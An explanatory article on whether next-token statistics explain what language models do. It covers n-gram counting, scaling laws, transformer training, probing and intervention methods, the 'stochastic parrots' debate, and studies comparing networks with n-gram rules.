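# Can a statistical model of text explain everything generative AI does?

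## What a language model is and how it is trained

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the preceding text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a language model at their core, and this loop produces their essays, computer code and proofs. The model initially gets its probabilities from a large body of human writing, so some people hold that statistical regularities in text explain everything such systems do. Judging that claim requires knowing what these regularities are and how the model learns them.

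### Predicting by counting

The simplest language models are tables of counts. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences in a corpus, or collection of text. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) build a bigram model, which counts pairs of adjacent words, from a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". With a marker at the start and end of each sentence, the counts for the words that have more than one possible successor are as follows.

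| Preceding word | Times it occurs | Next word | Times it follows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | I | 2 | 0.67 |
| (start) | 3 | Sam | 1 | 0.33 |
| I | 3 | am | 2 | 0.67 |
| I | 3 | do | 1 | 0.33 |
| am | 2 | Sam | 1 | 0.50 |
| am | 2 | (end) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sam | 2 | I | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sam | 2 | (end) | 1 | 0.50 |

Each number in the last column is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" given "I" is 2/3.

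Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For "I am Sam", this is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9. The same table gives 1/18 to "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", which appears nowhere in the corpus. Even a table of pair counts can therefore produce new sentences, so a new sentence is weak evidence that a model is doing anything more sophisticated. However, the table gives "I am ham" a probability of zero, because "ham" never follows "am" in these three sentences.

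Pair counts can also reflect more than grammar. In a corpus of 9,332 queries to a restaurant database in Berkeley, "chinese" follows "want" six times and "english" follows it once. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this difference may be cultural rather than linguistic, since more people look for Chinese food than English food.

Counting works less well as the sequences get longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a corpus of about 23 billion. That vocabulary allows some 127 trillion three-token sequences, over 5,000 times the number of tokens in the corpus. Nearly all of those sequences therefore have a count of zero, including many that are good English. Short sequences, however, leave out relevant context. After "The keys that Anna left on the table", the next word should be "are", but a bigram model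 uses only "table" and will probably favour "is".

### Loss, and how it falls

The standard measure of a language model is its loss, which is the average surprisal of the actual next token. A token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token predicted with certainty has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.25 gives 2. Under the bigram model above, "I am Sam" has a total surprisal of about 3.2 bits over four predictions, counting the end of the sentence, or 0.8 bits each. "I am ham" has infinite surprisal because it contains a word pair that never occurred in the training text, which the model therefore gives a probability of zero. Practical n-gram models avoid this by reserving a little probability for such pairs.

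Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the test. When test sentences get into the training data, which is called data contamination, the model looks better than it is.

Low loss is harder to achieve than it may sound. For example, if a model has learned only that some two-digit number follows "17 + 25 =", and gives all ninety the same probability, its loss on the answer is about 6.5 bits. A model that can add has almost no loss, but neither does one that has seen this exact sum many times. The loss on one familiar sum therefore doesn't show whether a model can add or has memorized the answer.

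Loss falls predictably as language models grow, and this is one of the best-documented facts about them. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (or weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as the other two were not the limiting factor. The curves are power laws, so each doubling of one of these quantities reduces loss by the same proportion. For parameters, the reduction was only about 5%. The shape of the network, such as whether it had many narrow layers or fewer wide ones, had little effect.

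*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) kept the smooth curves but revised the advice on how to spend a computing budget. For the computation that had gone into a model named Gopher, it recommended a network a quarter of the size and four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and it outperformed Gopher. The formula that came out of this work, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives it, is

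L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. The second and third terms shrink as the model and the corpus grow. E does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of natural text, the surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor because a writer could have gone on in more than one way.

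These "scaling laws" are fits to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems. They also become less accurate the further they are extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. More importantly, loss is an average over all kinds of tokens. It can fall smoothly while a single skill follows almost any path, since the tokens that depend on that skill may be a tiny share of the text.

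### The transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these networks, describes the computation roughly as follows.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Each layer has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions. The network computes a "query" at each position and compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information flows from the key's position to the query's. In the sentence about Anna's keys, attention can carry the information that the subject is plural past the words in between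 to the last position. The other part transforms the vector at each position separately, and often seems to be where the network retrieves facts. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training sets the network's weights without anyone entering counts from the text. The weights start at random values, which give useless predictions. A training program runs the network on a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction and does the same with the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. Kaplan and colleagues typically repeated the step 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch.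 After training, the model retains information from the text only in its weights.

The weights are a fitted function from text to probabilities, not a stored table. A full table of pair counts for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 2.5 billion cells and covers only one preceding token. The largest network in that study had a window of 1,024 tokens but only 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than the table has cells. This comparison is rough, because a table that left out the zeros would be much smaller. The function might still behave much like a table of counts, and researchers have tested this by replacing networks with n-grams.

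### Three stages of training

The stage described so far is called pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus, mostly web pages, books and code. No one has to label the data, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next in the text. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

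Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples that people have picked or written for a purpose. The training method is usually the same as in pretraining, gradient descent on the loss over the next token. Often the examples are instructions paired with good responses, and after training on enough of them the model responds to instructions instead of merely continuing them. In 2022 OpenAI partly used this approach to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

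Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of target text. The model generates outputs, and training raises the probability of those that score highly. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Training therefore reinforces outputs that the model generated itself, which may be unlike anything a human has written. This makes it harder to trace all of the model's behaviour back to a corpus, although how far this training changes the model's output distribution is a separate question.

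Current products have been through all three stages, and they often use tools too. Software around the model lets it search the web or run a program, and adds the results to the text the model continues. So when a chatbot multiplies correctly or reports yesterday's news, the answer may have come from a calculator or a search engine. Experiments on base models without tools give much clearer evidence about what a model gets from predicting text, so it matters which kind of system an experiment used.

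### Probes and interventions

A model's outputs alone often don't show how it produced them, as the sum above showed. Researchers therefore also study its activations, the vectors the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from these vectors. To test whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, for example, researchers could collect the vectors at the last word of several thousand unfinished sentences and label each one by whether the subject is singular or plural. They would then train a probe on most of the vectors and check how well it labels the rest.

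If the probe gets nearly all of them right, the number of the subject can probably be read from the activations, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways to misread such a result. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with plural subjects. A powerful enough probe may be computing the property itself from other information in the vectors. The information may also remain from earlier processing without any later layer using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

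The control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is a partial remedy. Researchers give the same inputs random labels and train the probe again. If the probe still does well, it can learn arbitrary pairings, so its success on the real property means little. A much higher score on the real property than on the random labels is reassuring about the probe, but it gives no information about what the later layers do.

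To test whether the later layers use that information, researchers need to intervene by changing an internal activation and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the example, they would shift the vector at "table" in the direction that the probe associates with singular subjects, leave the input text unchanged, and let the network finish. If "is" now becomes more probable than "are", the later layers do use the information. An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which could be the same whether or not the later layers used the information.

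In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to alter a language model's activations. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. But Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also reports intervention studies showing that probes don't always find such features. So a good probe result is best treated as a hypothesis that the model uses the feature, to be checked case by case.

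Researchers commonly use two other kinds of intervention. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, such as from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, and check whether the output changes to match. In amnesic probing, they delete the direction that the probe found and check whether the model gets worse at its task.

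Interventions have weaknesses too. If deleting a piece of information changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because networks often hold the same information in several places. If a shift does change the output, it may also have disturbed other properties or made the network process the text in a way it normally doesn't. Even a clean success shows only that one representation matters. When researchers isolate the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, those parts typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in it, according to Barez and colleagues. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how specific the prediction was. Almost any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes next, but it is unlikely to change "are" to "is" by accident and leave the rest of the sentence making sense.

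## What the claim says and what would count against it

The idea that language models only reproduce the statistics of text owes much to two papers. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. A year later Bender and three co-authors wrote about the risks of ever larger language models and called such models "stochastic parrots". People have since used both papers to explain or dismiss what the models can do, although neither was written to explain what a product like ChatGPT does.

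### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller made their case with a thought experiment. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, call it a close cousin of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rule book. The octopus story goes like this:

1. Two castaways on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable.
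2. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which knows nothing of life on the surface, taps the cable. It finds patterns in the messages and gets better and better at predicting the replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts replying to one castaway in the other's place. In everyday chat she doesn't notice.
4. She invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for comments. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it can send the kind of compliment that her friend used to send.
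5. A bear attacks her. She has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has nothing useful to send.

Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus never learns what the words mean, however well it predicts them. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things outside language that a speaker wants to get across. The octopus receives only the expressions through the cable. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* points out that the technical argument rests on this definition. Anyone who accepts the definition hardly needs the octopus example, because a learner that receives only expressions can't learn how they relate to intents.

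In the story, Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will fail when something new happens. They made a similar prediction about arithmetic, with "Three plus five equals". Researchers can test these predictions, but a fair test is hard to set up because it needs a problem whose answer is missing from the training text. A chatbot that gives sensible advice about bears and sticks is a poor counterexample, because the web has plenty of advice about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

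Gomes and Shyam reply that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its object. People know a great deal about places and particles they have never observed directly, and they use what they already know as evidence for more. The texts that models learn from draw on centuries of observation and experiment, so they are "tightly tethered to the world". This is a good answer to the claim that indirect contact can never be enough, but a weaker one to the octopus argument, because a person who learns about Antarctica from a book already knows what cold feels like. The two sides disagree about what counts as knowing, but they could agree on every sentence the octopus would send.

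### What the parrot's authors claim

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the environmental impact and financial cost of large models and the biases in their largely undocumented training data. The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a passage on why readers find the output coherent. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and without reference to meaning.

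The same passage denies that the text is "grounded" in an intention to communicate, in a model of the world, or in a model of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, takes "grounded" to describe what the text is based on, regardless of what the network contains. On this interpretation, a chatbot that looks up a train in a live timetable is still only responding to more text, and a map of the railway inside the network might not count against the passage either. On a plainer interpretation, the passage denies that such a map exists, and researchers could find one with probes and interventions. Salvaggio has the most trouble with the denial about the reader, because companies tune their models on people's ratings and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

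Bender still held the original view in 2026. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form" and that readers supply the rest by imagining a mind behind the words. She gave the same account in two Spanish interviews, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) and El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) add that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. Understood this way, the parrot phrase describes what kind of thing a language model is rather than what it will do, so no test score could refute it.

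Some of Bender's other statements do imply predictions about how models behave. In a 2024 lecture that the student newspaper The Student Life covered in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender compared a language model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers, and said that when its output is correct "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this is false of any model that consistently scores well above 25 percent on new four-option questions. Bender may have meant that nothing in the system is directed at truth, so its accuracy depends on what people happened to write. This reading is more plausible, and it predicts errors where their writing is wrong or lacks the answer.

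A footnote in the encyclopedia article also gives what Bender calls an "alternative hypothesis" to claims of reasoning. On this hypothesis, the system models the distribution of word forms in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. Bender asks for a theory of how the system, as built, does better than chance. That is a fair request, but the alternative hypothesis needs such a theory too, because "modelling the distribution of word forms" could mean keeping something like a table of counts or carrying out whatever computation predicts the text best.

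In a 2026 blog post, Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, applies the phrase "stochastic parrots" to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build on them. She defends the phrase partly as a guard against treating the models as human. Salvaggio explains in *on flocks* that he has also stepped back from using the phrase for agentic systems, which act through tools.

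### One phrase, many claims

Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase and gives a verdict on each.

| Version | Claim | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model is only a set of transition statistics between tokens | Refuted |
| Unreasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Increasingly hard to defend |
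| Optimization-artifact | Apparent skill is a surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar input | "Very ill, or dying" |
| Frozen knowledge | The model can't update beliefs, since its weights are fixed | Dead |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social normative | The model can't answer for what it says, so it can't take part in giving reasons | Evidence can't refute it |
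| Spiritual | The model lacks some non-computational ingredient | Evidence can't refute it |

Manheim thinks people keep using the phrase "stochastic parrots" because it is ambiguous. People who disagree about nearly everything else can all apply it to language models, and a critic who loses the argument over one version of the claim can switch to another without saying so.

A transformer that writes text within a fixed window is a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense if we count the whole window as its state, because the next state then depends only on the current one. But this definition doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. They can't be counts of whole windows, since even most three-token sequences never occur in a corpus. Manheim rejects the further idea that the model's probabilities are only statistics of which token followed which. Bender and colleagues didn't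 make that claim, since they treated transformers as a step beyond n-gram models.

### Three readings and what they rule out

Three readings of "it's all statistics of text" differ sharply in what behaviour they rule out. Suppose a model is given this story to continue: "Ann swapped the contents of the salt jar and the sugar jar. Then she put a spoonful from the jar marked *sugar* into her tea. The tea tasted". A person would continue with "salty", but in most text, sugar in tea goes with "sweet".

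The surface reading explains behaviour by which words follow or accompany which in the training text. It predicts that the model will answer "sweet", or at least be strongly biased towards it. One correct answer would be only weak evidence against this reading, because "swapped" and "salt" also occur in the story and might shift the model towards the correct answer. But the reading rules out reliable success across many such stories when the names, jars and order of events are changed so that the familiar word associations point to the wrong answer.

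On the learned-distribution reading, a model behaves as it does because it approximates the process that produced its training text, whatever internal computation that takes. People wrote that text, and people who write about jars usually keep track of what is in them. A model that predicts such writers well will rank "salty" first, and it may have to keep track of the jars itself. The reading is therefore compatible with a model adding, planning and building internal maps, provided that these help it predict text.

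The claim rules out behaviour that depends on something other than the text. If two models are trained on the same text but with different rewards or different random starting weights, and they behave differently, the text can't explain the difference. Some small differences are likely, because every real model is an imperfect approximation and the imperfections vary. Large and systematic differences would mean that the explanation has to include the reward, the starting weights or the design of the network.

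The formal reading is that the system outputs probabilities over tokens. This is true by construction, both before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't rule out any output. It would also be true of a network with random weights, or one that answered every question with "banana". Because it fits all of these networks equally well, it can't explain why a model writes "salty" and not "sweet".

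| Reading | What explains the behaviour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Which words follow or accompany which in the training text | Reliable success where those patterns point to another answer |
| Learned-distribution | An approximation of the process that produced the text | Behaviour that changes with the reward or starting weights while the text stays the same |
| Formal | The system outputs probabilities over tokens | Nothing |

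The learned-distribution reading is much harder to refute than the surface reading, but it is a weaker claim, mainly about where an ability came from. If a model adds two numbers by carrying the one, then "it learned this from text" and "it adds" can both be true. Someone who uses the learned-distribution reading to deny that the model adds is relying on the surface reading without defending it.

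### Why "it only predicts tokens" explains little

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy, which is arguing that a system can't have some capacity because we can also describe the system in humbler terms. One of their comparisons is a piano, which we can accurately describe as hammers striking strings. It doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. For that, one would have to show that nothing made of hammers and strings can. Similarly, "it only predicts tokens" rules out adding, planning or keeping track of a jar only if no process of predicting tokens could include them, and the phrase gives no reason to believe that.

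Gomes and Shyam reach a similar conclusion using formal language theory. In this theory, a language L is a set of strings. The derivative of L with respect to a token is the set of strings that form a member of L when placed after that token. If L contains only "I am Sam" and "Sam I am", its derivative with respect to "I" contains only "am Sam". Taking the derivative of that with respect to "am" leaves "Sam", and taking the next with respect to "Sam" leaves the empty string. A string belongs to L exactly when taking derivatives with respect to each of its tokens in order leaves a set that contains the empty string, so this procedure tests membership.

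Next-token training can be described in the same way, starting from the end of the sentence. Removing "Sam" from "I am Sam" leaves "I am", and the model is trained to predict "Sam" from that input. It is then trained to predict "am" from "I". Each training example is one step of a proof that the sentence belongs to the corpus. Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a way to acquire a language and implies nothing about how the model uses that language afterwards.

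That is right as far as it goes, but they add that it doesn't show what current models can do, since removing a bad argument against an ability isn't evidence for the ability.

### A current defence

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a version of the claim that describes the mechanism in more detail. They focus on abduction, or inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They argue that language models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". In their view, the process that produces the text is "driven solely by data correlations", with no explicit logical rules, deliberate hypothesis testing or reference to an external world model.

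They explain the appearance of reasoning in two ways. A model absorbs a vast number of facts because those facts shape how people write, and it also absorbs how people explain things. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then settle on the battery. They say this is because many people have written about cold batteries, and because writers who list possible causes often end by choosing one. Asking a model to think step by step helps for a similar reason, they argue, because written-out steps tend to accompany correct solutions.

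This account explains some errors. If explanations are far more common in text than admissions of ignorance, a model will tend to produce an explanation even when it has no good basis for one. If a patient has a rare disease with familiar symptoms, the model will lean towards the familiar diagnosis. These specific predictions could not be derived from the formal reading.

The claim that these systems lack a world model is less secure. Floridi and colleagues describe how training and sampling work, but their description would also fit a network that had learned to represent the contents of Ann's jars. They acknowledge that researchers disagree over whether these systems form implicit models of the world. They also allow that the systems are more than "dumb" parrots and can recombine known pieces in new ways, which they prefer to call statistical inference. If that counts as statistical, the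 word covers both matching a template and combining two facts to answer a new question, the two possibilities the surface reading was supposed to separate.

Floridi and colleagues also consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They answer that the training data may have included many similar examples. They suggest, for instance, that GPT-4 may do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual analogies, because its training data contained descriptions of such puzzles. This could be true, but without access to the data it is a guess. This explanation also risks making the claim impossible to test, if every success is attributed to the training text and every failure to a lack of understanding.

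They avoid this by committing to a prediction. If someone changes the format of a puzzle, people can adapt, while the model may fail because it had learned only the template. They cite work in which slight changes to analogy problems caused models to fail. In this part of the argument they name GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the evidence is mostly about systems several generations old. The prediction is still worth testing on newer models.

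Floridi and colleagues also say that models generate hypotheses but lack an outside feedback loop for evaluating them. This fits base models better than current products, because reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers adds such a loop during training, and tools can add one during use. They reply that a model augmented by other systems "only proves the point", and they may be right about the bare language model. But then a statistical model of text no longer explains everything the augmented system does.

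### Is it only correlation?

The charge that generative AI is "merely correlational" is different from the charge that it is "merely predicting tokens". The first is usually based on the ladder of causation, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification of questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Suppose a town's barometer reads low on half of all days. Storms follow on 90 percent of those days and on 10 percent of the others. On the rung of association, the question is how likely a storm is when we see a low reading, written P(storm | low), and the answer is 0.9. On the rung of intervention, the question is how likely a storm is if someone forces the needle down, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(low)). Moving the needle doesn't affect the weather, so the answer is the overall frequency of storms, 0.5.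 A counterfactual question is about a particular day in the past, such as whether a storm that followed a low reading would still have come if someone had held the needle up.

The records of readings and storms alone can't show whether moving the needle would change the weather. In an imaginary town where the needle did control the weather, the records could be the same, and P(storm | do(low)) would be 0.9. To tell the towns apart, someone has to move the needle or already know something about how barometers work.

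Matej Zečević and colleagues applied this to language models in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They asked how a system that learns from correlations can often answer causal questions correctly, such as whether altitude affects temperature. Their explanation is that people have written the causal facts down. The words for altitude, temperature and causing occur together in text because writers know about the connection. On this view, a model can pick up that pattern and repeat the fact without doing any causal inference. Zečević and colleagues describe this with what they call a meta structural causal model, in which the variables can stand for causal facts about some other system.

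This is a convincing account of how a model could answer familiar causal questions, but it proves less than it seems to about the limits of what can be learned from text. The ladder restricts what we can conclude from records of barometers and storms, but a corpus also contains reports of people doing things, such as a child pushing the needle down and the sky staying clear. If these reports are representative, a storm follows the words "she forced the needle down" in about half of them. A model that learns this statistical fact about text has learned P(storm | do(low)), which is a causal fact about the weather, even though the model was trained only on correlations in text.

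Real reports are less reliable, since people write up surprising results more often than dull ones and repeat one another's mistakes. Even so, the fact that a model learns correlations doesn't imply that it can only answer questions about correlation. The remaining question is whether it can reach causal conclusions that nobody has written down. One could test this by describing an invented machine, leaving out what happens when someone jams a particular lever, and asking the model what would happen. Repeating known causal facts would help little. A system with tools can also run its own experiment, and then some of its information comes from the result rather than the training text.

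### Evidence that can separate the readings

Behavioural dissociation means choosing tasks on which the readings predict different behaviour. The jar story is a small example, and researchers have even invented languages so that models could not rely on familiar text. Consistent success on such tasks counts heavily against the surface reading. Failure is weaker evidence in its favour, because a model can fail for other reasons, such as failing to use part of a long prompt. Dissociation also depends on the experimenter knowing which answer the surface patterns make more likely, and with a corpus of trillions of tokens the experimenter often has to guess.

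Outsiders usually can't check whether the puzzle was in a commercial model's training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model on a corpus they built themselves, so they know whether it contains the answer. They can also fine-tune copies of one model on sets of examples that differ in a single respect. Controlling the training text allows the most direct test of the learned-distribution reading, which is to keep the text the same and change the reward or the starting weights. But results from small models and artificial corpora may not hold for large models.

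Changing a model's activations helps when several mechanisms could explain the same behaviour. If a network represents what is in each jar, changing that representation should change the output from "salty" to "sweet". The surface reading gives no reason to expect such a specific effect. The learned-distribution reading is compatible with it, so a successful intervention doesn't count against that reading, but it can show what computation the network performs.

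The most direct way to test the surface reading is to compare the network with explicit counts. Researchers build an n-gram model from the network's training text and measure how often the two make the same prediction. Close agreement on some behaviour would be good evidence that counts are enough to explain it. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it rules out only the counts that the researchers tried, and longer sequences or more flexible matching might do better.

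## Replacing the network with counts of word sequences

If the surface reading is right, a large enough table of counts should behave much like a language model. But data is already short for counts of three-token sequences, and the shortage is far worse for five tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10^23 such sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest n-gram model built by then. It covers 5 trillion tokens of text, which can contain at most one in 60 billion of the possible five-token sequences.

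Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, so a better measure is how many tokens immediately before a given position in a new document also appear as a sequence in the corpus. Liu and colleagues measured this with 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, after removing documents that overlapped with the test documents. At half of the positions, the longest matching sequence was at most six tokens long.

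### Matching as far back as the corpus allows

Infini-gram makes the most of what there is. At each position it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus, and predicts from whatever followed that run:

P(next token) = count(run + next token) / count(run)

In the three-sentence corpus about Sam and the green eggs, "Sam I do" never occurs, but "I do" occurs once, followed by "not", so the model predicts "not" with probability 1. Liu and colleagues sorted all the positions in their corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, which makes finding a sequence much like finding a word in a dictionary. They did this instead of storing a table because even a five-token table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

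On new human writing, this method gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a five-token model. The method's rate rose above 75 percent when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at finishing words like "hippopotamus" and names like "Trinity College" once they had begun, but poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowledge of a fact.

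The 47 percent measures how often the counts agree with human writers, not with a network. Liu and colleagues also found that the counts and networks make errors on different tokens. When the network Llama-2 gave the actual token very little probability, the counts still predicted it correctly more than 20 percent of the time. Mixing the two reduced perplexity, a measure computed from loss, by up to 73 percent. If the network had already contained the counts, adding them should have helped much less. Some of the gain may come from documents in the Pile that Llama-2 was not trained on.

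### Choosing a rule for each prediction

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares networks directly with a more flexible kind of count. For each of the last few tokens, a rule keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a blank that any token can fill. The prediction is based on counts of the tokens that followed the resulting pattern in the training text.

In the earlier example, "The keys that Anna left on the table", let each word be one token. A rule that keeps only "table" will probably favour "is". A rule that keeps "keys" and drops the six words after it uses the counts for words directly after "keys", so it will probably favour "are". A third rule keeps "keys" and replaces the six words with blanks that match any word, so it uses every passage where "keys" is seven places before the word to be predicted. With up to seven tokens of context, there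 are 378 distinct rules.

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter network on TinyStories, a 480-million-token set of children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter network on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each prediction a network made on held-out text, he picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the network's, then checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token.

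| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | Match on TinyStories | Match on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest run that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps the last few tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The result in the bottom row depends on picking the rule after seeing the network's answer, and with 378 attempts, some rule might match by luck. Nguyen checked for this by measuring the distance between the rule's probabilities and the network's, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the richer rules do approximate the network better.

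A bigger problem is that the counts don't determine which rule to pick. Nguyen makes this point too, and calls his result a description of the network's predictions rather than an explanation. In the example, the right rule is the one that keeps "keys", and choosing it in advance requires knowing that "keys" is the subject. Choosing the rule may be most of what the network contributes.

The top row is a fairer test of the surface reading because its rule doesn't use the network. It matches about half of the network's top predictions. For simplicity, Nguyen left out better ways of combining counts, so a stand-alone n-gram model could probably do somewhat better.

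### What the counts leave over

Even the best of the 378 rules fails to match the network's top prediction 21 percent of the time on TinyStories and 32 percent on Wikipedia. Some of these mismatches matter little because both words are reasonable. In one story about a girl who loved to climb, the network's first choice after "She" was "would" and the rule's was "climb", and either could begin a good sentence. Other predictions partly reflect random variation between training runs. When Nguyen trained five networks on the same stories in different orders, the rules fitted best where the five agreed.

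The remainder must also include whatever the rules can't express. They can't use a word more than seven tokens back or a pattern that exists only in the prompt, such as a name the story has just introduced, and they can't treat words as members of a category. Nguyen thinks the strongest models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that rules over categories of words might describe more of what these models do. But those rules would no longer be counts of which words follow which, and with enough of them the surface reading would become the learned-distribution reading.

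In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that three quantities explain up to 98 percent of the variance in the probabilities the models give to words: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

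The 98 percent figure is less decisive than it sounds, partly because it is the best case among all those versions. It also concerns differences in probability across a great many words, and some of those differences exist only because common words are more probable than rare ones. The test sentences had no capitalised words after the first, which excludes most names. A formula could do very well on this measure and still rank "sweet" above "salty" in the story of Ann's jars. Word statistics clearly influence models, and Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probability of the output affected performance, but this is much weaker than showing that word statistics fully explain what models do.

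Their experiment also bears on the learned-distribution reading. They trained three kinds of network, only one of them a transformer, on the same text in the same order, with six random starts each. After the first 80 training steps, the probabilities these networks gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher. At least for small models and ordinary words, this is what one would expect if behaviour comes mainly from the text.

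Networks also move away from short sequences as they train. In the experiments of Michaelov and colleagues, predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences, while resembling the shorter ones less and less. Larger models moved further away. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports the same trend in the Pythia models, whose predictions had a correlation with five-token counts from Wikipedia of 0.57 at 70 million parameters but only 0.44 at 2.8 billion. But Nguyen's more flexible rules matched models trained on Wikipedia about equally well at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the larger models may partly be switching from simple patterns to more complicated ones.

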